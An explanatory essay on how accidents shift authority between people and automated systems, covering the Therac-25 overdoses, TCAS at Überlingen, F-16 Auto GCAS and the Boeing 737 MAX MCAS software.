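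On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and quickly pressed return through the rest of the form. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but because of a programming error the software checked for changes only during the first part of that time. The screen displayed an electron treatment and the turntable moved to match, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The operator switched it on, saw "Malfunction 54" and an apparent underdose, and pressed P to proceed. The patient was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him, and he died five months later.

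AECL's engineers could not reproduce this fault either, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator corrected the same slip, and another patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until he could trigger the fault at will. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after he explained how fast they had to type.

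On 15 April AECL wrote to every hospital with a temporary remedy. Staff were to disable the cursor-up key by pulling off its cap and taping its contacts open. Operators who made a typing error then had to re-enter the whole prescription. The remedy was quick, cheap and reasonable as a stopgap, but it restricted the operator and left the software controlling the beam. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. It declared the machine defective and demanded a plan for permanent corrections.

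AECL's first plan, in June 1986, included a circuit that would cut off the beam without relying on the software. The FDA spent the rest of the year asking for details and test plans. On 17 January 1987, before hospitals had received the changes, a second patient in Yakima received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86. He died in April from complications related to the overdose. An AECL manager said the planned changes would have prevented the accident. The long review had therefore delayed changes that could have saved him, although AECL had added to the delay by ignoring requests for a test plan.

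A different programming error caused this overdose. On each pass through a routine, the software added one to a counter, and it skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was at zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command to set up the machine when the counter was at zero and the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient.

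In February 1987 the FDA concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. The FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. The final plan in July included the independent turntable monitor that the Hamilton consultant had recommended 22 months earlier, along with hardware to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse. Operators could no longer press P after a dose fault.

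The monitor would not have prevented every overdose. In Tyler the turntable was where the operator wanted it, so a device that checked only its position would probably not have detected a fault. The full shutdown that Canada requested might have prevented the second burst to the first Tyler patient. An interlock on the turntable should have prevented the last overdose in Yakima.

Three decades later, Leveson, in *The Therac-25*, wrote that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them.

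### Who can refuse a change?

AECL changed the Therac-25 after the FDA declared it defective and refused to accept weaker plans. Bodies that only investigate have no such power. Some of England's patient safety investigators told Peerally and colleagues that they had softened recommendations after the recipients called them unachievable. One official who received recommendations objected that the investigators had not shown "the business case" or measured the scale of the problem, and another described "drowning" in recommendations from different bodies. A 2025 government review proposed moving the investigators into the health regulator, which can enforce its demands. Peerally and colleagues warn that this could compromise the investigators' independence.

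Regulators weigh cost and practicality, and may agree with the aim of a safety recommendation without requiring the change. The NTSB wants charter and commuter airlines to have safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling risks. Dan Pimentel reported in *Flying* magazine that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered a voluntary programme and was still studying whether a mandate was feasible.

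Manufacturers usually propose the remedy, because they own the design and know it best. This also lets them propose the smallest change that a regulator might accept. AECL proposed the disabled key and the limit of three presses. A Vancouver clinic had fitted an extra interlock, which AECL dismissed as redundant. Airlines can also postpone a modification that a manufacturer already offers, as China Airlines did before its Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994.

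Users sometimes resist safeguards and sometimes demand them. Before AECL installed the first Therac-25, operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, so AECL let them copy data with the return key. This made the fast editing in Tyler possible. After the accidents, hospital physicists formed a user group and pressed AECL for hardware changes. Leveson and Turner give users much of the credit for the eventual repairs. A union may resist a fix that takes authority from its members, which is consistent with the pilots' union's preference for soft limits.

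### What acceptance rates measure

Recipients accept most of the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* lists rates of 80.5 per cent for 1988 and 82.2 per cent for 2008. The rate changed so little between those years that it is probably a running total, in which a bad year might not show. In about 2019 the trade magazine ISHN reported that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80 per cent of over 14,900 recommendations. The FAA, quoted by Pimentel, estimates that about 80 per cent of the time it agrees with the NTSB on what to do.

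Recipients vary widely around these averages. The US rail regulator had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis that Trains.com covered in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The centre may have counted differently from the NTSB, but definitions alone probably don't explain a gap between 6 and 80 per cent.

Even a high rate does not prove that accidents became rarer, because the NTSB closes a recommendation once it judges the response adequate. On 15 April 2026, for example, it closed three recommendations that followed the crash of a De Havilland Canada aircraft, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page. Part of the mechanism that controls the aircraft's pitch had unscrewed in flight, and all ten people on board died. The NTSB found the manufacturer's actions adequate, but it will take years of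 flying to learn whether the fault recurs, and even then the evidence may be weak because the failure is so rare.

The rate also depends on what investigators ask for. An agency could raise it by requesting only training and revised manuals, and a recommendation softened in advance counts as much as a strong one. Refusing a recommendation can be reasonable, because some are mistaken or cost more than they are worth. Making a recommended change also doesn't guarantee a good result. AECL redesigned the turntable switch, one of the changes the Canadian regulator wanted, and four more patients then received overdoses.

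## When do accidents lead to machines overruling people?

The Therac-25 accidents led regulators to take authority away from software, but some aviation accidents have led to machines being given more. After mid-air collisions, regulators ranked a machine's order above an air traffic controller's. After planes flew into the ground, the US Air Force let a machine take the controls from the pilot.

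### Two orders at once

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners first gives a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that warns the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the two aircraft keep converging, it gives a resolution advisory. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". In the early 2000s, air traffic controllers learned of these orders only if a pilot told them by radio.

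On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan saw two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, converging. The trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept following the controller's instruction while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The 747's captain then dived to avoid the DC-10, and the aircraft passed about 135 metres apart. About 100 people on the 747 were hurt.

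Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, the same conflict killed 71 people. A Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 freighter was flying to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing paths, and a control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. One controller was working while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Engineers were upgrading the centre's systems that night, so he lacked some of his usual aids.

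Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the aircraft's recorders in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic. | TCAS warns of traffic. The crew have already been discussing the other aircraft, which they can see on their display. |
| 43 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
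| 36 | TCAS orders a descent. The captain, alone at the controls, begins it about two seconds later. | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot flying pushes the nose down. |
| 33 | | A pilot in a rear seat points out that TCAS says to climb. The instructor, who is in command, replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 30 | | The pilot flying pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
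| 29 | | The controller repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it. The controller then describes the Boeing as ahead to the right, but it is to the left. |
| 27 | | The pilot flying pushes the nose down again. |
| 22 | TCAS orders a faster descent. | |
| 13 | The crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich. | |
| 8 | | TCAS orders a faster climb. The pilot in the rear seat again says so. |
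| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. | |

The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller had not told the Boeing to leave 36,000 feet, and if it had stayed there, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Switzerland asked the BFU to record that simulations had shown the aircraft would also have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had accurately followed their first TCAS resolution advisories.

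Crews therefore needed a rule about which order to follow, and there were good reasons to prefer TCAS. It gave compatible orders to both crews, whereas the controller spoke to only one. It also reassesses the threat every second, faster than radar screens refresh. Most importantly, TCAS intervenes only after controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart, so the controller may already have misunderstood the situation. The controller in Japan had confused two flights, and the one in Zurich noticed the conflict too late and misstated the Boeing's position.

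### Why the crews could read the rules differently

Official guidance in 2002 mostly favoured TCAS, but not consistently. International guidance quoted by the BFU advised pilots who received conflicting orders to follow the resolution advisory. Germany's published flight information told pilots to follow every advisory unless they could see the other aircraft and judge that no change of path was needed. Even then, they were never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory, because TCAS might be coordinating with the other aircraft without their knowledge. Yet the same document stated that TCAS "does not alter the respective responsibilities of pilots and controllers", which a pilot could take to mean the controller was still in charge of keeping aircraft apart. Germany's air traffic regulations described the system's orders as recommendations.

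The airlines' manuals also differed. The Boeing's operator told its crews never to manoeuvre against an advisory, while Boeing's own training manual called such a manoeuvre only "not recommended". The Tupolev's manual told crews to follow the advisories, but it also called carrying out controllers' instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional aid. A crew that read this literally could reasonably conclude that the controller's instructions took priority.

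Training probably widened the gap. Both Boeing pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev crew's course scheduled 40 hours of theory and eight of practice, but the practice took place in an aircraft on the ground. They learned what the advisories meant, but did not practise choosing between an advisory and a controller telling them to hurry.

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS advisory to climb. It listed incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS rules among the underlying causes. Russia disagreed in a statement printed in the BFU's appendices, arguing that the crew could not climb because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. But the recorded data put the Tupolev at about 36,000 feet when TCAS first ordered the climb, and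 the plane took about 20 seconds to descend to 35,500. Russia's argument may explain why the crew did not reverse course later, but it doesn't explain why they initially chose to descend.

Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, because they were on the same radio frequency and could hear the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. To do so, the captain would have had to disobey TCAS within seconds because of a call addressed to another crew. A rule that relies on pilots to work this out is weaker than one that specifies in advance which order both crews must obey.

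### Giving the machine's order priority

Japan's investigators asked ICAO to make clear that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Germany's BFU recommended the same on 1 October 2002, three months after the Überlingen collision. ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it.

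The rule moved authority from the controller to TCAS for less than a minute at a time, but the pilots kept control because TCAS still could not move the aircraft. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, sets out how the controller gets that authority back. The crew must tell the controller immediately if an advisory requires them to depart from an instruction, and must return to their last assigned level once TCAS reports they are clear of the conflict.

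The amendment did not satisfy the BFU. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, lists all 19 of the bureau's recommendations. In May 2004, six months after the rule changed, the BFU asked ICAO to clarify how pilots should respond to advisories, improve training to increase pilots' trust in the system, and have advisories sent automatically to controllers' screens. It also wanted the manufacturer to reword its TCAS manual.

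Many of the other recommendations concerned the Zurich centre, including minimum staffing and a backup telephone system. They addressed a cause that the new rule could not, because giving TCAS priority does not help a lone controller notice a conflict earlier. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

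Engineers changed the software as well. At Überlingen, TCAS kept ordering the Tupolev to climb while the plane descended alongside the Boeing. A later version, 7.1, is better at reversing its orders when one crew does the opposite. It also replaced a confusing spoken order, "adjust vertical speed", with "level off". The old order always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the reverse. The aviation journalist David Learmount described one who flew through his assigned level and passed 2.4 km from another aircraft at the same height. The changes made orders easier to follow and reduced the danger when a crew didn't follow them, which a rule about priority could not do alone.

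### How often do pilots obey?

A rule that gives an advisory priority works only if pilots follow the advisory. EUROCONTROL checked whether they do, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder can transmit the details of an advisory to radar stations on the ground, so analysts could compare each advisory with what the aircraft did next.

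The first release, in 2020, covered 1,184 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. FlightGlobal reported that after eight seconds pilots were following 38 per cent of them correctly and doing the opposite of what 33 per cent instructed. *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), from the international associations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), called the trend "alarming".

EUROCONTROL then removed duplicates, leaving 1,176 advisories, and added a second scoring method. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives both sets of results. Method A, the original, checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Method B also gives credit to a pilot who is changing vertical speed quickly enough to reach it. The table shows results from this later edition only.

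| Result | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| All advisories followed, after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| All advisories followed, after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Flown in the opposite direction, after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Climb orders followed, after 8 seconds | 22% | 30% |
| Descend orders followed, after 8 seconds | 25% | 34% |

The methods differ so much because eight seconds is barely enough time. ICAO's standard pilot takes five seconds to react and then changes vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of g, or about 483 feet per minute every second. Therefore:

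time to comply = 5 seconds + (change in vertical speed ÷ 483)

A pilot in level flight who must descend at 1,500 feet per minute needs 8.1 seconds (5 + 3.1) to reach that rate, so a pilot who does everything right will narrowly fail an eight-second test.

The problem is worse for "level off" orders, which made up 65 per cent of the total. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the order comes, the standard pilot needs more than nine seconds to stop the climb. After eight seconds the aircraft is still rising at about 650 feet per minute, which Method A can count as flying in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski checked the cases with this label and found that most were late responses of this kind. The claim that a third of pilots flew the wrong way therefore comes mostly from the scoring method.

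Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives a higher figure, stating that crews reacted correctly to 58.7 per cent of advisories overall and to 33.7 per cent of climb and descend orders. These percentages match Method B's results for airlines and cargo operators combined. They fall to 55 and 31 per cent when business jets, military aircraft and others are included. Airline pilots did better than most other groups, and business jet crews followed only 40 per cent of advisories.

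The results for level-off orders probably overstate the danger. TCAS projects a climbing aircraft's path as if it will keep climbing, so it may order a crew to level off when they were already about to do so, a thousand feet from the other aircraft. A pilot who waits a few seconds in that situation is unlikely to cause a collision.

Climb and descend orders are a better test, and compliance with them was poor by either method. The most worrying cases are those like Überlingen, in which the machine orders a crew to leave level flight and climb or descend. By Method B, pilots were following only two of 38 such orders after eight seconds, and radar detected no response in 24 cases. The numbers are small, though, and some of the pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight.

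The consequences are harder to measure. Among close encounters with descend orders, the aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically when pilots complied (five cases) and 250 feet apart when they did not respond (nine cases). EUROCONTROL could not estimate how many collisions pilots had risked. The study also has no figures from before 2003, so it can't show whether the rule improved compliance.

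It also did not investigate why pilots disobeyed. The *TCAS RA Survey*, an earlier study of the same problem, suggests that gaps in training are part of the reason. About 5 per cent of pilots involved in such events reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, and training covered less common advisories, such as those that send one aircraft through the other's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. Pilots may also disobey because they can see an aircraft outside and think there is no danger. The pilots' association warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one TCAS is tracking.

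Some crews don't receive the orders. Of 122,068 airline flights in two weeks of the same data, 696 spent at least five minutes at altitude with TCAS set to give only traffic warnings. Another 1,715 had it switched off, broken or missing. Airlines are allowed to fly with broken equipment for a limited time, but other aircraft then have to avoid them without coordination.

### Letting the autopilot fly the order

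If pilots respond late or weakly, the autopilot could respond for them. Airbus built a mode that does this and described it publicly in February 2009, more than a decade before EUROCONTROL's study. The mode arms when TCAS issues a traffic advisory. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot flies it, aiming for a vertical speed just inside the range TCAS specifies. Once the conflict is over, the autopilot steers the aircraft back towards the altitude the crew had selected.

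The mode gives control to the autopilot by default, so the aircraft now follows the order even if the pilots do nothing. Previously, they had to act to comply. The pilots keep the authority to take over at any time, and they can also fly the manoeuvre by hand from the start, with guidance on their displays.

In simulations under SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, automatic responses did better on average than pilots' responses. This is to be expected, because an autopilot doesn't need the five seconds allowed for a pilot to react. But automation could still make one type of manoeuvre go worse, so an airline would need to check each type separately.

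Airbus reports that crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of advisories, based on more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft. This shows that pilots accept the mode, but not that it helps them avoid more collisions. Airbus also has an interest in selling it. EUROCONTROL's data show no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they do not record which aircraft had the mode, so they cannot be used to test its effect independently.

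Airbus has fitted the function to new A330s since 2012 and to new A320s since 2017, but found it active on only slightly more than 30 per cent of all A320s and A330s in service. Some of the rest already had the necessary equipment and only needed the function activated. Pilots who fly some aircraft with the function active and some without it have to remember two procedures and check before each flight which one applies. They also need to stay in practice at the manual procedure, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

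Airbus has a second function that prevents some advisories. When an aircraft is about to reach its assigned altitude and TCAS warns of nearby traffic, the autopilot slows the climb or descent early, so TCAS is less likely to order the crew to level off. This may improve compliance as much as automating the response does, because pilots who hear fewer unnecessary orders have less reason to doubt the rest.

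### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

The US Air Force went further because its pilots were often unable to respond. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter. Many of these pilots were disoriented or had lost consciousness in a hard turn at low altitude.

Engineers first tried warnings. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-16 received six different warning systems over the years, but the rate of these accidents per flight hour did not change. Amy Burns, who managed the replacement programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that warnings cannot help an unconscious pilot, and that they often sounded too early, so pilots learned to ignore them or switched them off. Burns gave no figures for the accident rate and was promoting the alternative, but her explanation fits the experience with false alarms in Therac-25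 clinics.

Researchers had worked on automatic recovery since the 1980s, but a serious effort to build a system for everyday use began only in 2007, after the Pentagon ordered the services to identify and prevent the main causes of aircraft accidents. The Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16s in September 2014.

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map, and works out the highest ground ahead. It also continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency pull-up at that moment. When that path is about to touch the terrain, the software takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then gives control back to the pilot.

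The hardest decision was how late the system should act. If it intervened too early, it would spoil low-level attacks and pilots would switch it off, as they had switched off the warnings. The team asked test pilots to fly towards the ground at many angles, and found that they did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team then set the system to act when the pilot had between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left to react. A pilot who is awake and aware should almost never get that close, so the system rarely interferes with a manoeuvre the pilot intends to complete.

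That timing also removes most of the dispute over authority, because the software takes over control that the pilot has already lost. With half a second left, the pilot still has authority, but nobody can notice the danger and recover in that time. The software works like a hard limit that applies for only a few seconds, and the pilot can still override it by switching it off, which may be necessary if it malfunctions, or by pulling harder than it does. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered well above the height at which the software alone would have done so.

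In 103 test flights, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. In May 2016, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight, and the system rolled his F-16 upright and recovered it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A warning could not have saved him because he was unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the most recent count available, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014.

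The count of lives saved is more reliable than most such counts, although it still depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The system acts only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has less than a second to prevent it, so few of the pilots it is credited with saving are likely to have recovered on their own. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents is less certain, because the laboratory developed the system and the claim is a prediction about accidents that have not happened.

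The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took longer to reach the older F-16s because their flight computers were analogue. There was no software to update, so engineers first had to design new hardware. The F-22 fighter got a simpler version that acts at a preset altitude instead of reading the terrain. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

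### When it makes sense for the machine to win

TCAS, the Airbus mode and Auto GCAS give a machine increasing power over people, but they do so under similar conditions.

| | TCAS advisory | Airbus mode | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left when it acts | Usually 15 to 35 seconds | The same | Less than a second |
| What it detects | Transponders of nearby aircraft | The same | The aircraft's position on a stored map of the terrain |
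| What it does | Orders a change in vertical speed | Flies the ordered change | Rolls level and pulls up |
| Whom it overrules | The controller | The controller, and a pilot who does not respond | The pilot |
| Who can still refuse | The pilot, if complying would endanger the aircraft | The pilot, by taking over | The pilot, by switching it off |
| When it hands back | When the conflict is over | The same | After the pull-up |

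The case for giving the machine control gets stronger as the time to act gets shorter. Inagaki reached the same conclusion about an engine failure just before take-off speed. A trained pilot with half a minute left can carry out an order, so a rule about whose order to follow is enough, but when only half a second is left, the machine has to act itself.

A machine that overrules people needs good information as well as speed, because acting quickly on bad information is dangerous. TCAS can detect only aircraft with a working transponder, and it cannot order a climb or descent to avoid one that does not transmit its altitude. Its designers also restricted it where its orders could do harm. Close to the ground it stops ordering faster descents, and lower still it gives no resolution advisories. Auto GCAS similarly depends on its map and could not react to a mast missing from the map.

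The tasks are also narrow. TCAS chooses only between climbing and descending, and Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre. Engineers could test that manoeuvre more than a thousand times, and a pilot can learn in advance exactly what the machine will do. Each intervention is also short, so the operator returns to a job that has hardly changed. Neither system requires a person to monitor it for hours and then take over in an emergency, the arrangement Bainbridge thought impossible.

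Accidents affected when machines gained authority more than they affected the technology. TCAS was already giving the right orders in Japan and over Überlingen, and researchers had studied automatic recovery for two decades before the F-16 got it. The accidents added evidence that the existing arrangement kept failing in the same way, despite warnings and training. In both cases, authority shifted to the machine, as that evidence supported. The change produced clear results for the F-16, but radar data show that many pilots still don't give TCAS the priority the rule requires.

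The conditions become harder to meet as the task gets broader. The Air Force laboratory also developed a system to prevent fighters from colliding with each other in training. It needs nine manoeuvres instead of one, and has to agree by radio with the other aircraft on which to use. One of the nine locks the pilot's controls until the danger has passed. Engineers also had to make sure that the system would not steer a fighter into the ground to avoid another aircraft, and that Auto GCAS would not pull one up into another aircraft's path. A heavily loaded transport aircraft such as the C-130 may not be able to climb over a mountain, so Burns suggested that it might have to turn away instead. The software would then have to choose a direction and start much earlier, when the pilot might still have a better plan.

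## When do accidents lead to machines losing authority?

TCAS and Auto GCAS gained authority because people kept failing in situations that left them little time. Machines tend to lose authority after accidents in which a machine acts on bad information and the people in charge cannot stop it. The best documented case is a piece of flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

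### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX is an update of an older model, the 737 NG, with larger engines that Boeing mounted higher and further forward. According to FAA (2020), the new engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft was close to a stall or in a hard turn. Airline pilots seldom fly in these conditions, but the aircraft had to meet the rule to be certified.

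Boeing dealt with this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. When that angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder, as the rule required. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

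On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could automatically move the stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser, or cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches between the seats. But they lost an override they were used to on the older 737, where pulling the column back stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing let it bypass that cutout.

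### How its authority grew

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. Indonesian investigators concluded in their final report on the first crash that software with this much authority needed a fail-safe design and a redundant system, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

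The Boeing 737 MAX carries two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, software that automatically pushes the nose down, used only one at a time. Some Boeing staff had noticed the danger, according to an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In December 2015, an employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, another was wrongly told that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty. That month, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

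Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" failure, the grade for failures the crew is expected to handle. It based this rating partly on simulator tests, which NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots faced none of the other warnings that one sets off.

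### Three flights

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's column shook throughout the flight, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised the problem, and the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor and trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention the stabiliser.

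The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the flight. The pilots countered each push with the trim switches, but their last corrections were too small, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor jumped to a reading 59 degrees above the right one. After two MCAS activations the crew cut power to the motor, as the procedure required. The stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder shows brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the crew had restored power. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

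### How far the stabiliser moved

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took:

2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

This matches the flight recorder data, in which MCAS first activated for about 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 on the Ethiopian one. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, MCAS would have stopped after 2.2 seconds.

Repetition made the larger limit far more dangerous. When a pilot used the trim switches and let go, MCAS reset. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, starting from wherever it then was. The pilot's own correction therefore made the next activation possible. If the pilot wound back *c* degrees after each full activation, the remaining error after *n* activations was:

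error = n × (2.5 − c)

A pilot who wound back 2 degrees after each activation would be 2.5 degrees out after five, the equivalent of one full activation. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, so two full activations with almost no correction between them could take it from neutral to its limit. These are worst cases, because a pilot could interrupt an activation partway and MCAS made smaller movements at higher speeds. But the Lion Air crew faced a new activation about every 18 seconds, so even small shortfalls would add up quickly.

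The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces on the trailing edge of the stabiliser. When the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators can no longer counteract it, and the pilots lose control even though they still have the authority to raise the nose.

### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it at once. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the response time in the FAA's guidance as three seconds, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) gives it as four. After four seconds, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser by 1.1 degrees, less than half its maximum.

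Boeing had evidence that some pilots would take longer to respond than it had assumed. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents from 2015 to 2018, alongside a typical response time of about four seconds. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines, though no rule specifically required it to. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

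One slow response does not show that most pilots are slow, but a "major" rating allows only about one wrong response in 10,000. If a ten-second response leads to a crash, even one response that slow in every hundred is about a hundred times the limit.

Both crews had minutes between the first MCAS activation and the crash. They were short of information and attention more than time. Their stall warnings were false, their instruments disagreed, and nothing on the panel identified MCAS as the cause. The pilot who recognised the problem on the earlier Lion Air flight was not busy flying the aircraft. The NTSB found that the three crews each responded differently and that none did what Boeing had assumed. It was evaluating Boeing's assumptions and left the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

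### What Boeing told pilots

Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of the older model to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. In June 2013, Boeing employees noted that if they presented MCAS as a new function "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser.

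On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign of MCAS that allowed it to work at lower speeds. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it when he made the request.

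Boeing replied that it had hidden nothing, since it had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and described it as new. Its chief executive at the time said that manuals should contain only what pilots need to fly the aircraft. Boeing did tell the FAA about MCAS, but an international review found that the information reached separate groups in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do. Boeing's argument about manuals is weaker, because although manuals can reasonably leave out details that pilots cannot use, pilots can use the knowledge that software may move the stabiliser repeatedly.

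Lion Air's pilots also lacked an alert that Boeing had meant every MAX to display when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not.

### First a procedure, then a redesign

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add the signs of a faulty sensor to the flight manual, along with instructions for pilots to cut power to the stabiliser motor and leave it off. The FAA had concluded from the flight to Jakarta that "an average crew with no prior awareness could sort out the failure scenario". But that crew had a third pilot to help, so the flight was poor evidence of what an average crew of two could do.

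The FAA also told Boeing to work on the software, but the 737 MAX kept flying in the meantime with a procedure as its main protection. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, as the procedure called for, but still crashed. This fits safety engineers' rankings, which treat procedures as a weak form of protection.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second crash. It then identified seven safety issues for Boeing to resolve.

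| Issue | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It activates once, and cannot do so again until the measured angle has fallen back below the threshold |
| Repeated movements could overpower the elevators | A limit on total movement leaves pilots able to hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
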